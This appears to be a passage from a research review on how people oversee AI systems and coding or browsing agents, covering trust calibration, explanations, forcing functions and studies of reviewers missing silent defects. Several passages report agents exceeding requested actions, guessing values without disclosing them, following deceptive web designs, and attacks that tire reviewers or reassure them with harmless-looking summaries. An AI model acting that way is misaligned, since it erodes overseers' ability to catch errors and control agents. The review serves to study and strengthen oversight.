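After each case, people rated how far they trusted the prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the AI's performance, most of them based on the cases that person had seen. The examples had little effect, whether they made the AI look good or bad. The group that learned about the limitation differed in calibration from the group with no examples on three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. There was no such difference on a 30-item questionnaire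 about trust in the system as a whole after the researchers adjusted for people's general attitudes. Calibration also did not improve with experience over the 15 cases.

The cases a person happened to get seemed to matter far more than the introduction. The researchers had divided the cases into five sets, and the set a person received accounted for over 30% of the variation in calibration on the case-by-case ratings, compared with about 3% for the introduction.

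Part of that gap comes from the way the study measures calibration. If everybody rated their trust in every prediction at 70 out of 100, people who saw a set of cases on which the AI was 70% accurate would look perfectly calibrated, while people whose set was 50% accurate would be off by 20 points. In the raw trust ratings, the set of cases explained about 6% of the variation and the introductions about 5%. So the cases people saw had a large effect on their measured calibration, but the study gives weaker evidence that people noticed how accurate the AI was on those cases.

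Ventura and colleagues measured only ratings, and participants didn't have to decide whether to send a patient to a doctor. The disclosed limitation was true and specific, but participants could do little with it because they couldn't take another photo. The researchers also didn't ask beforehand whether anyone thought that blur made no difference. Participants who already expected it to matter would have learned nothing new from the disclosure.

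### Readers who already have a theory

An older pair of studies suggests why the same information can help one person and bother another. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built the E-meter, a web page that rated how positive or negative a person's writing was. It gave each word a weight and added up the weights, so its ratings were often wrong. One user complained that it rated "I was not thrilled" as very positive because of the word "thrilled".

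In the first study, 12 students wrote about an emotional experience while thinking aloud. Some students who saw only the overall rating had no idea how the system worked, and one suspected that the rating moved at random. They seemed less confused once the researchers showed them which words had counted as positive or negative. But one student had already guessed, almost correctly, that the system compared the number of positive and negative words. Seeing the highlighted words made this student doubt the theory and think less of the system.

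The second study randomly assigned 41 people to see only the overall rating or the highlighted words as well. With coefficients rounded, its results amount to two lines:

overall rating only: perceived accuracy = 7.0 − 1.7 × mismatch

with highlighted words: perceived accuracy = 5.6 − 0.7 × mismatch

The highlighting reassured people when the mismatch between the E-meter's rating and their own view of their writing was more than about 1.3 points, and made the system look less accurate when the mismatch was smaller.

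Springer and Whittaker explain that people who find a system puzzling welcome an explanation of how it works, while people who think they already understand it focus on the flaws the explanation reveals. The second study supports this only indirectly, because it grouped people by mismatch, not by whether they had a theory of how the system worked.

The pattern looks worrying for an overseer. People knew how they felt, so a large mismatch between their feelings and the E-meter's rating usually meant that the E-meter was wrong. Those who saw only the overall rating judged its accuracy accordingly, but those who also saw the highlighted words became more forgiving of its failures. However, someone who got a correct rating but saw "thrilled" highlighted in green was justified in thinking less of the system, because they had learned something true about when it would fail next.

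A companion paper, *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), suggests that while users are working out how the system behaves, they may benefit from simple feedback that hides potential errors. This may suit an app about moods, but overseers need to see the errors, so it would be better to show them the details and explain what the errors mean.

### The case for judging first and checking

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into two main kinds. One gets people to consider the evidence for themselves, and the other helps them understand the AI system and its reliability. Sceptics think the second kind has been tested fairly and has mostly failed.

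Their first argument is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. Kim and colleagues note that people may trust a system more merely because it explains itself. A reader without the time or knowledge to follow the explanation will judge it by how fluent it sounds. Language models are fluent whether they are right or wrong, so fluency is no evidence that a particular answer is right. Writing better explanations won't solve the problem, because the qualities that make an explanation clear and satisfying also make it persuasive when the answer is wrong.

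Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer. Anyone can follow a route drawn through a maze and see whether it reaches the exit, but a list of the factors behind a prediction that a borrower will default doesn't let the reader check whether this borrower will. They think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 people in total, that fit this theory. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

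The sceptics' alternative is a cognitive forcing function, which is any feature that interrupts automatic acceptance, for example by making people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. In an experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), such features reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations did. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further and propose that qualified experts test AI outputs against established knowledge and real results. They argue that people can rely on a system because its performance is consistent and verifiable, without understanding how it works inside.

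Requiring overseers to examine each case before seeing the AI's output has a large advantage over any explanation because it doesn't depend on knowing what they believe. A clinician who has to read each CT scan before seeing the tool's score will look for a thin bleed even if they think a low score rules one out. The rule also protects against false beliefs that no interviewer has discovered, and it still works after the next software update.

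#### Where forcing falls short

Cognitive forcing functions have drawbacks that an explanation avoids. In *To Trust or to Think*, people preferred the systems that helped them less, and the forcing functions mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. Forcing can also be impractical. An overseer with 15 seconds per answer can't work out every answer first, and a developer can't write every code change before reviewing the agent's version.

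Forcing functions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three of them did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, participants all answered before seeing the AI's advice but still struggled to rely on it appropriately.

Committing to an answer first might also just make people stubborn. In Kıyak's study, medical students committed to a diagnosis before seeing ChatGPT's answer, and they kept their diagnosis about 85% of the time. Stubbornness protects people from bad advice but also makes them reject good advice, so trials of forcing functions have to count these false alarms too.

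People who form their own judgement before seeing the AI's output still have to decide what to do when the AI disagrees. Suppose a clinician reads a scan first and suspects a faint bleed along the skull, and an AI tool then gives a score of 3%. If the clinician believes that a low score rules out a bleed, they may well drop the suspicion.

### The untested alternative

Defenders of explanation can reply that none of these studies identified people's mistaken beliefs and then tried to correct them. Most readers already know that ChatGPT makes mistakes, so a warning about this adds little. An argument for an answer isn't about the system. Participants in the skin-lesion study were told about a real limitation, but nobody had checked whether they needed to be told. These results count against explanations written without regard to what readers believe, but they don't show whether an explanation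 targeted at a mistaken belief would do better.

Some findings suggest that more specific content does help. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describing where an AI system tends to fail improved error detection and appropriate reliance across three kinds of task, while general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it reviewed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites research in which explanations helped people decide what to delegate by clarifying how human and model reasoning differ. But these studies too seem to have drawn the content from the AI's behaviour or from the question, without first measuring readers' mistakes.

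There is also a reason to think that checking and explaining need each other. An overseer who weighs up the effort will check an output when

p × L > c

where p is the chance, in the overseer's own opinion, that this output is wrong, L is the harm of accepting a wrong one, and c is the cost of checking. Sources and better tools lower c. A general warning raises p for every output, while a targeted explanation should raise it only where errors are likely.

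At the fictional payment company, checking edited tests is quick and often reveals a bad change. But a reviewer who takes a green mark as proof puts p at zero, and won't open the test files even if it takes five seconds. This may be why so many of Theta's users never clicked on a source. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation was small and can't establish which came first, but we would expect it if people's beliefs determine whether they check.

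The reply is right that experiments on general explanations can't rule out targeted ones, but it provides no evidence that targeted ones work. Some of the sceptics' objections would also apply to targeted explanations. Readers might take a frank account of one weakness as a sign that the vendor is honest and thorough, and then worry less about the weaknesses it leaves out. Targeted explanations would also help little where overseers can't check the outputs they doubt. In Kim's experiment, sources alone raised discrimination by about half a standard deviation, without anyone interviewing the participants. A company that can afford only one improvement would have better evidence for adding links that people can check than for writing targeted explanations.

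## Studies of people overseeing AI agents

An explanation can only help overseers who make mistakes because of something they believe. Overseers may also miss an error because they are in a hurry, the agent never showed them what it did, or they don't know the subject well enough to recognise the error. Several recent studies followed people's work with agents closely enough to begin telling these causes apart.

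### Checks that can't reveal the defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and failed visibly in two. Automatic checks passed the correct code and the code with silent defects, but failed the rest with a comment that pointed out the problem. Participants could hand in their work only after it passed. The instructions told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

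Of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, participants fixed 28.

| What people did about the silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
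| Fixed it | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily expose this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. An overseer would misread the evidence if they saw a balance of $50 after a $50 charge and a $50 refund and accepted it as correct.

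People did something beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so a reminder to review the code carefully would have told most of them to do what they thought they were already doing. Their checks often couldn't distinguish good code from bad. A check is informative only if its result depends on whether the work is right:

odds that the work is right after a check = odds before × P(result | right) ÷ P(result | wrong)

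The agent's first version was right in a third of the tasks, so the odds that it was right were 1 to 2. All the correct code passed the checks, but so did half of the wrong code. A pass therefore doubled the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance that the code was right. Rerunning an example that the defect didn't affect would not change the odds.

Participants were much more confident than that. In 79% of the tasks where they missed or failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They couldn't have known how many defects the researchers had planted, but their confidence should have been lower when they missed one. In the first round of three tasks, it was only slightly lower, averaging 4.12 for unresolved defects and 4.30 for resolved ones. This would make sense if confidence came largely from the pass, which looks the same either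 way. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 3.49 when the defect remained and 4.14 when they fixed it.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found a similar problem in an experiment with 86 programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true when the program reaches it. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Their ability to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, measured by d′, was only about 0.6. Plain-language explanations of the assertions did not help overall.

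After the first round, Dissanayake's participants learned how their solutions had really performed. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28%. They were better at recognising a defect once they had evidence of it, but they didn't check more often. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. One would hope that a targeted explanation has a similar effect, because participants learned from the feedback that a pass hadn't meant what they thought. However, everyone received the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement. The results count only defects, not false alarms.

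### A clearer display of the agent's steps

If people miss errors because an agent's work is hard to inspect, a better display might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests of this idea at Microsoft Research, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

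In the first study, participants used the existing display, a long list of the agent's actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't on the official website but decided to trust it.

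The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a specification that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain the differences. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable (one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical"), but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price.

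For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full record of the agent's work and linked each requirement to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. The counts below are calculated from their published averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
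| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display didn't help people catch any more errors. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People did find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

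The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have sent the doubtful cases for a second review. That difference disappeared with the new display. However, each average for wrong answers is based on only 11 judgements, and the confidence interval for the increase barely excludes zero, so a larger trial might not find the same result.

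The display may have caused some of this confidence. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's own record listed as met, and the researchers deliberately kept the tick when the record was wrong. Participants could also search the web and redo the task themselves with either display, which may have hidden an advantage of the new one.

### Rules of thumb that developers use

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The study took place at Microsoft, where 12 of them worked. Most never deliberately followed an agent's reasoning while it worked. They set limits beforehand, agreed on a plan with the agent, and reviewed the finished code, using four rules of thumb to make the review manageable.

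| Rule of thumb | What it assumes | Is it a belief about the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| If the plan is good, the work is good | The agent does what its plan says | Yes |
| If the tests pass, the code is correct | The tests cover everything that matters | No, it is about the tests |
| A quick look will reveal any problem | Serious errors are visible on the surface | Partly, since it depends on what the agent's errors look like |
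| Trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | The agent knows the subject better than the reviewer does | Partly, but the reviewer often has little choice |

One developer gave two different agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed. This also reflects a belief about agents, and it could mislead, because agreement is weak evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

People can use a rule of thumb while knowing that it sometimes fails. Several developers said that relying on test results was only as safe as the tests were good. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the rules as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to inspect, rather than as laziness. A developer who knows that tests can miss things and accepts the risk doesn't need to be reminded. Researchers would need the kind of survey used in the mental models method to distinguish these developers from those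 who treat a passed test as proof.

Some developers felt they had to review all of the code again after each fix, since the agent might have changed other parts. As at the fictional payment company, having to repeat the review gives people a reason to accept doubtful work even when their beliefs about the agent are correct.

The interviews took place in mid-2025, and participants mostly gave their agents small tasks. Glancing at the result may be much riskier after an agent has worked alone for a day.

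### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

Giving overseers more time and outside sources doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to each judge GPT-4's answers to 48 difficult questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. For each question, they gave a probability for each answer, saw GPT-4's response, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

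After the research, participants were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. They ended up right on about 74% of the questions, and would have done just as well by accepting every answer. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by the same AI, but it didn't help.

Recchia and colleagues think people became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the AI's answer. In one question, people had to choose which of two Lojban sentences correctly translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". Both options began with the same words for "At the funeral, I", but the AI's list of things to check still included those words. Confirming them would make the AI look competent without giving people a reason to prefer either option.

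Participants had a roughly accurate idea of how often the AI was right, so this isn't a clear case of a false belief about it. Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation either. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answers averaged 73%, so online sources may have been misleading or hard to understand on some questions. A stronger test would compare the two groups' accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong.

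In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the 192 participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning a chatbot. They were more accurate than the other half when the chatbot's original answer was wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall. This benefit was found in an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that making people consider the alternative answer can help even without changing their beliefs about AI.

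### Which failures an explanation could fix

The failures in these studies have at least five kinds of cause, and a targeted explanation would suit some much better than others.

| Cause | Example | Could a targeted explanation help? |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about the agent | The agent always follows its plan | Yes, if it describes how the agent departs from plans and where this shows |
| False belief about what a check proves | A pass means the code meets every requirement | Probably, if it names what the check leaves out |
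| No time or attention | Approving a request without reading it | Only by reducing how much there is to check |
| No access to the evidence | The agent guesses a price and doesn't mention it | Hardly, because someone has to make the evidence visible |
| Too little knowledge of the task | Seeing a wrong total and not realising it is wrong | No, the overseer needs training or a colleague's help |

Targeted explanations are a natural way to correct **false beliefs about the agent**. For example, O'Brien and colleagues found chat logs in which programmers mistakenly thought a chatbot had run their code. But learning more about how a system works isn't always useful. *From Use to Oversight* reports an experiment in which 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested text with planted language errors. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the others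 also learned how it worked. The second group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. A pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite, so the result needs repeating. It fits the idea that understanding how a system works can make people comfortable with it without helping them see where it fails.

**False beliefs about checks** may matter more in programming. Dissanayake's participants had heard that the checks covered only basic functionality, yet some still took a pass as proof that the code was correct. It would have been more useful to tell them, "The checks don't test refunds, so try a charge with an equal refund." Someone could write that warning by comparing the tests with the request, without knowing whether the code had a defect. One participant noticed, unprompted, that the supplied example didn't test whether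 the code ignored capitalization, and found that the code didn't ignore it.

Attention can fade even in people who know that an agent makes mistakes. Dissanayake's participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only suggestive. If the effect is real, people knew the agent could fail but stopped acting on that knowledge after one success. The effect of an explanation read on the first day would probably fade too, unless the software repeated the relevant part when it was needed.

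Permission requests have a similar weakness. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, including actions that went beyond what they had asked for. Participants who had to approve each action allowed 40% of the overreaching ones they were asked about. The approval rate doesn't show whether they misunderstood the action, thought it was harmless or clicked without reading. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues conducted 18 interviews and surveyed 115 practitioners. They found that the amount of scrutiny depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task, among other things.

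**Missing evidence** is a different problem. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners understood what they could see and review, but were less clear about the agent's decisions and its use of data. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a test of whether monitoring tools can find important choices that an agent never showed its user, such as assumptions it made to fill gaps in the instructions. The tools must also locate the supporting evidence so the user can check it. An explanation could warn people that an agent sometimes guesses prices, but they would still need to know which price it had guessed.

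**Knowledge of the task** made a large difference in Dissanayake's experiment. Self-described beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Even so, an explanation of the agent seems unlikely to teach a beginner to recognise faulty code.

Researchers often cannot tell which of these causes led to a particular failure. Someone who stops after a pass may think it proves the code is right, may be tired, or may not care much about a laboratory exercise. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the work were important. To measure how much false beliefs contribute, researchers could ask people beforehand what a pass proves, correct the mistake for a random half of those who get it wrong, and compare how many defects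 and false alarms each half produces.

### Do agents overload any reviewer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that better explanations won't be enough, because current agents demand more attention than people can give. An overseer has to pursue their own goal while approving actions, judging results and anticipating side effects. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, so people start approving requests without looking. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill they need to intervene, which Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. If developers then train agents on these approvals, they may reward actions that overseers let through because they were tired.

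On this view, an explanation adds to what overseers have to read, and it relies on the attention and judgement that heavy use of AI wears down.

Participants who fixed a silent defect in Dissanayake's experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, which involved a single function. At that pace, someone working for eight hours without a break would get through about 44 functions, and a coding agent can easily write more than that in a day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes from the industry's own evidence that approving actions one by one is already under strain. It also mentions work at Google DeepMind in which researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or reassure them with harmless-looking summaries.

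But overload can't explain all the failures. Dissanayake's participants reviewed one short function at a time and still left 43 of 71 silent defects in place. Reviewers would not have known to test a refund just because they had less to do.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents on websites with 16 kinds of deceptive design, such as settings that assume the user's consent. The agents often went along with the deception, sometimes even after mentioning it in their written reasoning. Human supervision made avoiding the deception more likely, but it also narrowed the supervisors' attention and tired them.

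The evidence that overseeing agents erodes skill is weaker. Some of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. A convincing test would follow the same overseers for months. In Dissanayake's experiment, people with more experience of agents were no worse at fixing silent defects, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Dhanorkar's interviews support the argument that developers take shortcuts, but Passi co-wrote both the interview study and the paper that makes the argument, so the two aren't fully independent.

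To improve oversight, Mitchell and colleagues propose asking for approval less often, grouping related actions for review, giving overseers breaks, and having them regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to check whether overseers are still paying attention. These proposals are untested, and most don't depend on changing what anyone believes about the agent.

A targeted explanation could still reduce overseers' workload if it showed them what they can safely skip. At the fictional payment company, reviewers could start with the 20% of changes in which the agent had edited test files. But if errors are spread evenly through the agent's output, no explanation can help overseers decide where to look, and the organisation has to hire more reviewers, improve its automatic checks or give the agent less to do.
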